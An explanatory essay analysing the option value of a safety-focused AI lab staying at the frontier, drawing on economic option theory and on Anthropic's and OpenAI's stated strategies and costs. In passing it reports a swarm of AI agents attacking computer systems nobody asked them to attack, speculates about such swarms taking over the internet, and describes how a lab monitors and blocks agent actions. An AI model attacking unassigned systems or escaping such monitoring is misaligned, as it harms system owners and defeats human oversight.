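# The option value of keeping a safety-focused AI lab at the frontier

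## The argument that being at the frontier buys future influence

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "The frontier" means both these models and the few companies that build them, which people in the field call labs, although several are now very large businesses. In December 2026 the leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a ranking from 17 November that combines many tests into a single score, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behind them. The order depends on the tests used. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which covers tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance, put GPT-6.2 Astra ahead. Positions also shift within months. In early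 September Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google only seventh among developers, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese firms Moonshot and Z.AI.

A safety-focused lab is an AI developer that says reducing catastrophic risk is a main reason it exists. Catastrophic risk is the probability of harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control. Anthropic is the clearest case of such a lab, yet it builds a technology that it considers potentially one of the most dangerous in history. Anthropic calls this a "calculated bet" in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its model Claude should think and behave. If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than leave it to developers who care less about safety.

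Much of that bet is about influence. Its defenders believe that a lab at the frontier will have much more say in what happens when the stakes are highest than a lab that stayed out or fell behind.

### The premises

Proponents state the parts of the argument in different places and with different emphasis. Put together, they run as follows:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not any particular safety-focused lab helps to build it.
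2. A critical period will arrive, meaning the months or years in which a few decisions by developers and governments largely settle how dangerous advanced AI turns out to be.
3. A developer's influence over those decisions depends on its having frontier models at the time.
4. A safety-focused lab would use that influence well.
5. The present costs of staying at the frontier are therefore worth paying.

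Holden Karnofsky has argued at some length that powerful AI is coming anyway. Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025; he is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company's success. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he disagreed with the common view that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would rather go slowly but speeds up for fear of the others, and any company that joins in is part of the problem. He thinks this explains almost nothing about AI, because too many developers either do not believe in the risks or do not mind them, and so would not want to slow down even if others agreed to. He expects that Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it withdrew, because they would have a better chance of winning and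 could recruit more easily. If everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies altogether, he would expect progress to slow slightly. He would welcome the slowing in itself but thinks the trade-off would be bad overall.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), adds a geopolitical reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

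The case for expecting a critical period, rather than steady change that institutions can adapt to, rests mostly on speed. Once AI systems can do AI research, each generation helps to build the next. In an interview published as *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky said that developers might then go from systems near human level to far more powerful ones within months or a few years. He conceded that without such a jump he would be tempted to work on other problems and deal with AI as it developed. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He also cited a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that a more capable swarm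 with similar faults could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. By November he was calling the present the "most treacherous stretch" of the journey.

Future influence depends on having frontier models partly because a company that trains the newest models is well placed to find out what they can do and share that evidence with everyone else. Having frontier models also gives the company credibility with competitors. When a successful company already uses a safeguard, rivals can see that the safeguard is compatible with success, which is what they most want to know.

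Karnofsky's 2023 interview gives a third answer, which is that AI systems could supply research labour. Enormous numbers of systems with roughly human ability could work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. In a few months they might do the equivalent of thousands of years of human research. It would then matter a great deal which company had such systems first and how it used them. One developer might have them work on making future systems safe or measuring the dangers, while another might have them design still larger models or sell them for the most profitable uses.

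Amodei cites Anthropic's record as evidence that a safety-focused lab would use its influence well. He writes that the company has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Karnofsky was more guarded in 2023, before he worked at Anthropic. He said everything depends on how a lab weighs risk to society against its own success, and that it has to give success some weight to have any influence.

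Two other arguments for having a safety-focused lab at the frontier often accompany this one, and neither depends on there being a critical period. The first is that safety research requires frontier models today, because some dangers and some safety methods appear only in very capable systems. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* expresses this view, and Anthropic shares it. The second is that a careful lab takes investment, staff and customers that would otherwise have gone to a developer with lower standards.

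### The promised benefits

What a lab is meant to gain by holding its place comes under three heads, and most of the gain lies in the future.

The most modest form of influence is the safety demonstration, in which a lab might show that a precaution works without spoiling the product, or that a certain kind of model is dangerous. Karnofsky puts much of his hope in precautions that burden a company little. He told 80,000 Hours that a company with good judgement can accept a very small "tax" for a very large gain in safety, which gives other companies less reason to refuse the same measure. His example was Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it much harder for users to trick a model into giving dangerous help. Some demonstrations are possible now. But Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that many of its most serious concerns might arise only with systems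 near human level, so the most important demonstrations would have to wait for those systems. A demonstration also reduces the danger from other companies' models only if those companies believe it and copy it.

In 2023, Karnofsky thought a careful lab at the frontier would probably be influential in discussions of how to regulate AI. He sees no route to a low level of risk without government policy, because only rules that bind everyone could take the companies out of a race. A frontier lab can test on itself policies that regulators might later impose, and can give lawmakers facts they lack. But governments decide when to regulate, so a lab may spend years building expertise and standing before a legislature takes up the subject, and the legislature may then listen to someone else.

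The power to slow down or hold back is the most valuable of the promised benefits and the most remote. At a crucial moment a lab might pause training, keep a finished model from the public, or use its lead for safety work instead of building the next model. It can withhold only what it has built, so it needs frontier models at that moment, and having had them two years earlier would not be enough. It must also recognise the moment, and Anthropic warned in 2023 that the signs of a very bad situation might be sudden and hard to spot. Then it has to act, quite possibly against its commercial interest. A lab that pays now for the ability to act later, with no obligation to do so, holds something close to a financial option.

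### From the OpenAI Charter to the race to the top

The idea that influence requires capability is older than Anthropic. OpenAI included it in its Charter, a statement of principles published in 2018. The company's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal effectively with AGI's impact on society, since policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also committed to using any influence it gained over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all.

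The Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Charter thus treats a place at the frontier as a means to an end.

Anthropic, whose founders included the team that led the training of OpenAI's GPT-3, published its own account in March 2023. Most of its argument there for working with frontier models concerns research. It brings in influence when it considers how hard safety might be, and says its role depends on the answer. If safety is fairly easy, little that Anthropic does will matter much for catastrophic risk. If the problem is hard but solvable, Anthropic's main contribution is to identify the risks and to find and spread safe ways of training powerful systems. If it is close to impossible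 to solve, the task is to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions can prevent the development of dangerous AI. Anthropic did not claim to know which case was true, and proposed to act as though the worst might be until it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

Karnofsky meanwhile included a successful and careful AI lab in his "playbook" for avoiding an AI catastrophe, a set of four measures that each help somewhat even if the others fail. The other three were alignment research; standards and monitoring, under which developers would test their models for dangerous abilities; and information security, which would make powerful models hard to steal. He told Wiblin and Harris that a successful, careful lab could fund safety research from its earnings, train people who would later become important elsewhere, and have a say in regulation. He was openly uneasy about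 this part of the playbook. He said a lab that chased profit and speed could do great harm by leaving everyone less time to understand what was happening, and he did not want listeners to conclude that they should start one.

In the July 2025 interview, Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, was more definite about what only a competitive frontier company can do. Such a company can develop cheap safety measures and spread them to the rest of the industry, tell the world what powerful models are capable of, and make responsible behaviour an advantage in recruiting, so that competitors have to behave more responsibly too.

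Amodei calls the last of these the "race to the top", and it has become central to how Anthropic describes itself. He means inducing rivals to adopt safer practices through example and competition, and says explicitly that he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build the unsafe kind. In his account of hiring, Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and a candidate with several offers chooses Anthropic partly because of it. Amodei then asks the new recruit to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes exert the same pressure. He thinks people underestimate how strong this pressure is because it is scattered and nobody directs it. Other companies can also copy any safety technique that Anthropic publishes.

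OpenAI has shifted its language. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, does not repeat the condition about the cutting edge or the promise to stop and assist. Altman writes that no lab can ensure a good future alone. He expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to make sure that serious problems have a solution before it proceeds further.

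Anthropic's theory of change has shifted less than its position in the field. The company trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude to the public only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In November 2026, with Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of the Artificial Analysis ranking, Amodei wrote that the theory of change "remains the same today", while proposing laws to limit the pace of AI progress. He added that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in front, but works better for the leader, who can do more to pull others upward, even though being ahead also accelerates the field.

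## What makes a deferred benefit an option

In finance, a call option is a contract that lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price, until a set date. The holder pays for the contract at the start and never has to use it. If the share rises above the exercise price, the holder can buy it and gain the difference. Otherwise the holder lets the contract lapse and loses only what the contract cost. Since the 1960s economists have applied similar reasoning to hospitals, forests, factories and climate policy, where people can pay to keep a choice open even without a contract. A lab that pays to stay at the frontier is in a similar position.

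### Option value in economics

In *Collective-consumption services of individual-consumption goods*, Weisbrod (1964) considered hospitals, national parks and urban transit systems. Most people rarely use such services and cannot predict when they will need them, and a service that has closed is expensive or impossible to restart. People who are not using a hospital may therefore be willing to pay something for the assurance that it will be there. The hospital can charge only its patients, so a private owner may close it even though it is worth keeping. Weisbrod argued that a subsidy might then serve the public.

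Zeckhauser (1969), in *Resource Allocation with Probabilistic Individual Preferences*, disputed part of this, arguing that the right to treatment is worth nothing in advance if the hospital will charge each patient the most that treatment is worth to them. People might still pay for relief from risk. Zeckhauser imagined a town of a hundred households in which one $10,000 house burns down every year. A fire engine that rents for $12,000 a year costs more than it saves, yet risk-averse households would together pay $13,815 for it. They would do better still with an insurance pool, at $100 each. Pricing an option therefore requires checking whether something cheaper would give the same protection.

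According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, option value in this sense arises only where people dislike risk, and it can be negative. Two papers on irreversible decisions introduced a different idea. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, objected to studies that treat uncertain environmental damage as if its size were known. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that might destroy public forests. A planner can keep the forest this year and still build next year, but cannot get the forest back after building. Henry proved that a planner who replaces uncertain benefits with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner does not mind risk. The averages leave out the value of being able to respond to later information, which Arrow and Fisher called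 quasi-option value.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* brought related work on business investment to a broad audience, according to *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013). *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) gives a simple example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, and next year the price will change permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At a 10 per cent interest rate, building today is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $386. The flexibility to wait is therefore worth $86, and a firm that builds today gives it up.

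In both the forest and the factory examples, the holder has a right but no obligation, at least one of the choices is hard to undo, and the holder learns something before the right expires. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* argues that uncertainty has no effect on the timing of an investment that can be fully reversed. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that postponing a decision has no benefit for someone who will learn nothing by waiting, and that new information is worthless to someone who cannot change their decision.

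### The value of deciding later

Fisher's derivation uses a piece of land, but it also applies to a lab. Suppose the lab makes decisions in two periods. In the first, it either stays at the frontier or leaves permanently, which corresponds to clearing the forest. Before the second, it learns the state of the world, θ. If it stayed, it can then continue or quit.

Let S(θ) be the worth of staying on in state θ and L(θ) the worth of being out. E stands for the average over all states, weighted by their probabilities. A lab that will learn the state before choosing can expect E[max{S(θ), L(θ)}], the average of the best choice in each state. A lab that must settle the matter now can do no better than the larger of the two averages. The value of deciding later is the difference:

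E[max{S(θ), L(θ)}] − max{E[S(θ)], E[L(θ)]}

The value of learning the state before choosing is never negative, because the lab can always ignore the information and do what it would have done anyway. (The general result is Jensen's inequality.) The value is positive only if the information would change the lab's choice in at least one state.

Suppose staying is worth +10 in a good state, where the lab's influence makes AI much safer, and −8 in a bad one, where its presence mostly speeds up a dangerous race. The two states are equally likely, and being out is worth 0 in both.

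| Plan | Good state | Bad state | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay for good | +10 | −8 | 1 |
| Stay, learn the state, quit if it is bad | +10 | 0 | 5 |

If the lab had to decide now, it would stay, with an expected payoff of 1. If it can wait for the news, its expected payoff is 5, so the option is worth 4. This equals the one-half probability of the bad state times the loss of 8 that the lab avoids by quitting. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) turns this calculation into a rule for investors, advising them to commit to an irreversible project only when the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the commitment will prove a mistake times the expected size of the mistake.

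If the lab would never quit, the third plan is the same as the second and the option is worth 0 instead of 4, however good the lab's information is. If the lab would quit in the bad state only one time in four, the option is worth 1.

Poor information also lowers the value. Suppose the lab has only a warning sign that is right 80 per cent of the time in either state. The lab will sometimes quit or stay when it shouldn't, and the option is worth 2.2. If the sign is right less than about 56 per cent of the time, the option is worth nothing, because staying has the higher expected value even after a warning.

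These figures leave out the holding cost. If staying through the first period costs 2, then staying but being ready to quit on bad news is worth 3, and staying regardless is worth −1. A lab that would quit on bad news should therefore stay, and one that would not should leave at once, even though both face the same prospects.

Traeger shows that the environmental and business economists' measures of the option, which Fisher had treated as equivalent, can differ. They do so here once there is a holding cost. Quasi-option value is the gain from learning, given that the lab stays, and it is still 4 because the lab pays the holding cost whether or not it learns anything. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the gain from being able to wait, compared with making the best permanent choice now. With a holding cost of 2, that choice is to leave, so the option is worth 3. If the cost rises to 6, Dixit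 and Pindyck's option value falls to zero and the lab should leave, but the quasi-option value is still 4.

Almost any position that someone might later use has some option value, so an argument for staying at the frontier needs more than a positive option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected another economist on this point. Quasi-option value is never negative, but the net benefit of preserving something can be.

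### Acting, quitting and expiry

The example concerns an option to quit, which is most similar in finance to a put, the right to sell at a fixed price. The options in the argument for influence are mostly options to act, such as pausing training.

A lab that quits gives up its position and stops adding to the race, but its rivals carry on. An option to act may therefore be worth more than an option to quit. If the lab could withhold a model in the bad state and achieve something worth 2 more than leaving, the plan would be worth 6 instead of 5. But the conditions for acting are harder to meet, since the lab must still have frontier models when the bad news arrives. Any lab can quit at any time, including one that has fallen behind, although such a lab has less to stop.

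A lab that exercises its option by pausing also loses revenue and, if the pause lasts long enough, its place at the frontier. Pindyck writes that a firm "kills" its option when it invests. A long pause could similarly end a lab's influence. If so, the lab would have to choose carefully when to pause, because it might not get another chance.

A financial option has a known expiry date. Bernanke's investor also faces a known deadline, after which the project is unavailable or too expensive, and the price of acting rises in the meantime. Pindyck mentions deadlines set by a patent about to expire or a competitor about to enter a market with room for only one firm. A lab does not know when its option will expire, because that depends on how soon rivals catch up, how long investors keep funding it, and whether governments make the decision for it.

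In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models rules that would slow AI development and bases the time limit on an estimate by the AI Futures Project. The project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. A company that paused alone might have less time, because some of its competitors are in the same country.

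Decisive evidence about the danger has to arrive before the option expires. Bernanke notes that uncertainty does not affect the decision to invest if it is unlikely to shrink soon. If the evidence comes only after rivals have caught up or the harm is done, the lab will have stayed at the frontier to keep an option it cannot use.

### Irreversibility on both sides

There are good reasons to treat leaving the frontier as irreversible. Pindyck traces a firm's investment opportunities to technological knowledge, reputation and market position, which it may have built up over many years. A lab that left would lose researchers and customers to its rivals, and could rebuild only at great expense. But a lab that only falls behind for a while, and keeps its staff and computers, can recover, as Google did in the autumn of 2026.

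An advance in AI capabilities is harder still to undo. Once a company has shown that something is possible, its rivals know that it is worth attempting. Nobody can recall a model after others have copied it, and businesses that depend on a model will resist giving it up. Each advance therefore closes options for everyone else. Researchers can no longer solve a safety problem before the systems that pose it exist, legislators can no longer write rules before an industry has grown up around those systems, and governments may lose the chance to agree on a limit while only a few companies could break it.

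Arrow and Fisher's reasoning applies to these options too. Suppose the world can advance to the next level of capability now or wait one period, and the payoffs are the same as before, +10 if the advance turns out well and −8 if it turns out badly. Advancing now is worth 1. Waiting, learning and advancing only if it is safe is worth 5, before subtracting the losses from delay. The world therefore has a reason not to move the frontier forward, just as a lab has a reason not to leave it. A lab that can keep its place only by pushing the frontier forward preserves its own option but uses up part of the world's option to wait.

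Defenders of Anthropic's bet can reply that if powerful AI is coming anyway, the world never had the option of waiting, or had it only for the few months by which the lab led the next developer. The size of the loss then depends on how much sooner the advance came because of the lab. This reply is only as strong as the premise that rivals would have made the advance anyway, and it is weaker if the lab's example spurs them on.

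Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, describes this two-sided problem in climate policy. Money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered, which is a reason to wait, but pollution does lasting damage, which is a reason to act. In his example, society can adopt a $2 billion policy now or decide in ten years, when it will know whether each ton does much harm or little. Adopting now sacrifices $1.330 billion of expected savings from delay and avoids $1.243 billion of expected damage, so waiting is slightly better. If the pollutant decays half as fast, the avoided damage rises to $1.492 billion and society should act immediately. The choice depends on which loss is larger and how long it lasts. Sims, another economist, notes that in work on environmental policy, the irreversibility of the spending often matters more than that of the damage. There is little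 reason to apply that finding to AI, where the worst loss is permanent human loss of control.

Gan distinguishes the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, which accumulates every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger model, which depends on how far the frontier moves. A pause removes the second danger while it lasts, but the first keeps accumulating because existing models remain in use. Extra time is valuable only if safety research done in that time improves protection, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much it does.

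The case for waiting also assumes that knowledge arrives in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and contrast it with dependent learning, where only development provides the information. Their example is oil off the coast of California, where nobody knows whether a field is worth exploiting until somebody drills. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, finds that the usual bias towards caution can disappear when a decision-maker can learn only by making an irreversible commitment.

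Labs that say safety research requires frontier models are claiming that learning about AI is dependent, meaning that it comes only through development. This is plausible for some dangers, but Fisher and Hanemann would then ask how much development is needed. An oil company can drill exploratory wells without exploiting the whole field, and a lab can study one unreleased model without selling it or starting on the next. They also thought most uncertainty about environmental costs was of the independent kind, which can be reduced without development. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of forest plants without clearing the forest, and safety researchers still have much to learn from existing models.

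A lab can also choose a position between leading and leaving. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) warns that some results about all-or-nothing choices need changing when the decision-maker can choose how much to develop. Staying a few months behind the leader might preserve most of a lab's option while closing off fewer of the world's options than leading would.

### Where the analogy with finance fails

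Traders can price an option on a share from the price of the share itself. Pindyck does something similar for the factory by combining the right to build it with a bet against the price of 8.5 widgets. The combination is worth the same next year whether the price rises or falls, so it must earn the safe rate of interest, which fixes the value of the right at $386. This method requires a traded asset that moves with the risk. No asset tracks the chance that humans lose control of AI, or the chance that a government will listen to a particular company. Without such an asset, Pindyck calculates the expected value of each plan and picks the highest. That calculation gave the lab's option a value of 4, but anyone who disputes the probabilities will get a different figure, and no market exists to settle the disagreement.

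When an option has no price, it is easy to count the same benefit twice. Fisher and Hanemann agree with their opponent that an analyst cannot estimate quasi-option value separately and then add it to the calculation, because it results from a proper comparison of plans. Someone who adds up the expected benefits of a lab's demonstrations, its voice in government and its power to hold back, allowing for the chance that it would use each of them, has already included the option value. The OECD also describes a study of forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues (2002), in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary values right. For a lab, the ordinary values are how much influence it would have and how much risk it adds.

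An option on a share pays its holder, who will therefore usually exercise it when that is worthwhile. But when a lab pauses at the right time, it bears the lost revenue while the gains go to the whole world. Weisbrod's hospital has the same problem, because many of the people who benefit from its being there pay nothing to keep it open. An option can therefore be very valuable to the world even if its holder would lose money by exercising it. The buyer of a call option can lose only the price of the contract, whereas a lab that stays at the frontier also adds risk for people who had no say in the decision.

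Buying an option on a share normally doesn't change the company's prospects. A frontier lab does change the situation it is waiting to learn about, because it competes for staff, publishes research and gives its rivals someone to beat. It may improve the odds, as Amodei hopes the race to the top will do. It may also do harm that remains after it leaves. The example put the value of quitting at zero, which assumes that leaving undoes everything the lab has done. If half of the loss of 8 remained, staying while being ready to quit would be worth 3, and the option to quit would be worth only 2. If all the harm happened before the lab learned of it, the option to quit would be worth nothing.

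More uncertainty makes an ordinary financial option more valuable, because the holder keeps the larger gains and avoids the larger losses. The same can be true of a lab's option to quit. With payoffs of +20 and −18, staying for good is still worth 1, but the option to quit rises from 4 to 9. This increase requires that quitting avoid the larger loss. If quitting still saves only 8, the option is still worth 4. It is also worth 4 if the good payoff rises to 20 while the bad one stays at −8, which fits Bernanke's finding that only the unfavourable outcomes determine the value of waiting.

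In Pindyck's climate model, making the harm from pollution more uncertain without changing its average raises the advantage of postponing the policy from $0.087 billion to $0.506 billion. The worst case is worse, but society has more reason to keep polluting because it would waste more by paying for a policy that proved unnecessary. The same reasoning would make greater uncertainty about an AI catastrophe a reason to delay expensive precautions, but in Pindyck's model society can always adopt the policy ten years later, and the damage in the meantime is proportional to the pollution. If humans could lose control of AI during the wait, they might be unable to adopt the precautions later.

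## What it costs to stay near the frontier

In the worked example, a holding cost of 2 was enough to make leaving the right choice for a lab that would never quit later. A real lab's holding cost has several parts. The lab may speed up the whole field and push its rivals to hurry. It has to raise huge sums and earn them back, it employs safety researchers who could be working elsewhere, and it makes compromises to stay competitive. Shareholders bear some of this burden financially, while the rest falls on everyone else as added risk.

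### Speeding up the field

A lab directly speeds up the field when it reaches a level of capability before anyone else would have. If it is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and the rival would have moved at the same rate without it, each milestone arrives three months early. Keeping the same lead for a second year does not bring the critical period forward by another three months, so a lab adds to this speedup mainly when it takes or extends the lead. A lab in third place brings no milestone forward in this way.

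Rivals learn from the lab's publications and products, hire people it has trained, and find investors more willing to fund AI after seeing the lab succeed. If this makes the whole field grow faster, the gains can build up year after year. The leading lab probably contributes most, because its rivals have the most to learn from it. But without the lab, its researchers and chips would have been used elsewhere, many of them by those same rivals.

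In November 2026 Amodei called it "a real tension" that leading strengthens the race to the top but also speeds up the field. In a footnote he rejected the common assumption that only the leader can raise rivals' standards, though he thinks a lab that is behind has less influence. He said Anthropic had handled the tension imperfectly and made many mistakes, but he thinks its record vindicates the strategy overall.

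He did not estimate the size of either effect, and the two might change differently with a lab's rank. A lab's effect on rivals may weaken gradually as it falls behind, whereas it stops speeding up progress directly once another developer is ahead. A lab in second place might then keep much of the benefit while speeding up progress less, which is why some people want safety-focused labs to stay slightly behind the leader.

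### The understanding that Anthropic would not lead

Some of Anthropic's early investors and staff believed that the company had already chosen not to advance the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested early, came away from talking to Amodei believing that Anthropic had committed to this. The writer Gwern Branwen discussed the subject with Amodei at some length in October 2022 and formed a similar impression. As he understood it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones, catching up after someone else had raised the standard. A critic of the company later reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which also invested in Anthropic, had understood the same thing.

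Most of this evidence is people's recollections of private conversations, but Anthropic's early conduct was consistent with it. The company held back its first Claude model in 2022, and Claude 2 was still clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4.

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said pushed the frontier forward. When an outsider asked whether it had a policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art, the company said no. Some employees said that holding back had never been an explicit commitment, only a description of the company's priorities at the time. Critics complain that Anthropic never publicly explained the change, and its new models now routinely advance the frontier.

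Amodei may have changed his mind, or his listeners may have heard a firmer promise than he made. Either way, an informal intention to stay behind did not last once the company could lead. Estimates of what it will cost to keep a lab near the frontier should include the chance that the lab ends up in front.

### How much faster Anthropic is moving

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

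Those figures measure volume, and Anthropic itself said the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the code would never have been written without AI, such as a batch of over 800 fixes in April, which one engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. Kwa, a researcher who examined the eightfold figure, notes that if coding takes half of an engineer's time and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, even instantaneous coding can only double the output. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that the other work has sped up too, or that engineers now produce a lot of code they would once have thought not worth writing.

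In September Anthropic tried to measure research as well, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July records and grouped them into categories. Claude then studied how people and AI carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude graded each on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading meant that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

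A lab can hand most of its work to AI and gain little speed if the tasks people keep are the ones that hold everything up. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Researchers disagree about how large a productivity gain would double AI progress. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that staff working about five times faster would be enough, while Anthropic thought it would take roughly ten times the gain it was seeing. Staff polls are also weak evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, among other faults.

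METR has since tried to measure the speed directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the assessment. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain it. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

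Anthropic has its own version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. On that index, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the figure was about 1.7 before it included recent models that Anthropic had not released. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

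All of this is good evidence that one company has sped up, but much weaker evidence of how far that company has sped up everyone else. Epoch AI found that the best score by any developer on the public version of the index started growing about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. That was long before Claude was leading any noticeable share of Anthropic's research. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek did more than Anthropic to show others how to build them. Amodei also says that AI has begun helping to build its successors across the industry. None of these measurements can show how fast OpenAI and Google would be moving without Anthropic, which one would need to know to work out what Anthropic adds.

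### Rivals' reactions

Each strong release gives rivals a reason to bring out their next model sooner and test it less. Even a company that doesn't worry about catastrophe has reason to delay a release to fix bugs and security holes, but it may not do so if it's afraid of losing customers. The pressure on rivals increases with the model's rank, since they have no reason to rush in response to a model that trails the field.

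Customers respond quickly. In *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, Willison (2026) cites Financial Times figures showing that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July after a sluggish start to the year, and by late August its annualised revenue had risen 35 per cent in the quarter. When revenue can change this much within weeks, a company has a strong incentive to answer a competitor's release. The figures don't show that any company cut safety testing because of Anthropic, and this would be hard to find out because companies don't announce such decisions.

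Anthropic may also attract new entrants by saying openly that it is working towards AI that builds its own successors. This makes the goal look more achievable and urgent to other companies and governments.

### Capital and revenue

Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion of it, but it has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's October filing for its stock market listing. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at that rate. The company is counting on rapid growth, but Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave at any time.

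These sums matter to the public because a company with fixed bills must keep selling models that customers prefer to competitors' models, which makes it more expensive to pause or withhold one. Investors' losses alone would not endanger anyone. Staying near the frontier also requires continued spending. When Anthropic led the field in June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that the lead "could be fleeting", particularly since Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion.

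Being in first place costs more in absolute terms, but lower-ranked labs may find their costs harder to cover because a leading lab attracts buyers and investors more easily. Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, whereas a lab in fifth place could face similar training costs with far less income.

Large fundraising can bring other obligations. When Anthropic sought investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, Amodei acknowledged that people would call it hypocritical, because he had written that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. He also recognised that the prospect of money in later rounds gives such investors some "soft power". He planned to see how much Anthropic could raise without conditions, and to refuse any that investors requested.

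### Safety researchers

Frontier labs employ safety researchers who could otherwise work for universities, governments or independent evaluators. This is a loss if they would have done more good there, and it continues for as long as they stay. The loss depends more on how many people a lab hires than on its rank, but a leading lab can offer higher pay and better models. Even people who check a lab's work may be offered jobs there. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the member's contribution.

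The more AI agents a lab runs, the more work it must do to monitor them. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automated system checked them before they took effect and blocked about 0.002 per cent. Another system flags around 100,000 conversations a week for further examination, and about 50 of those reach human reviewers.

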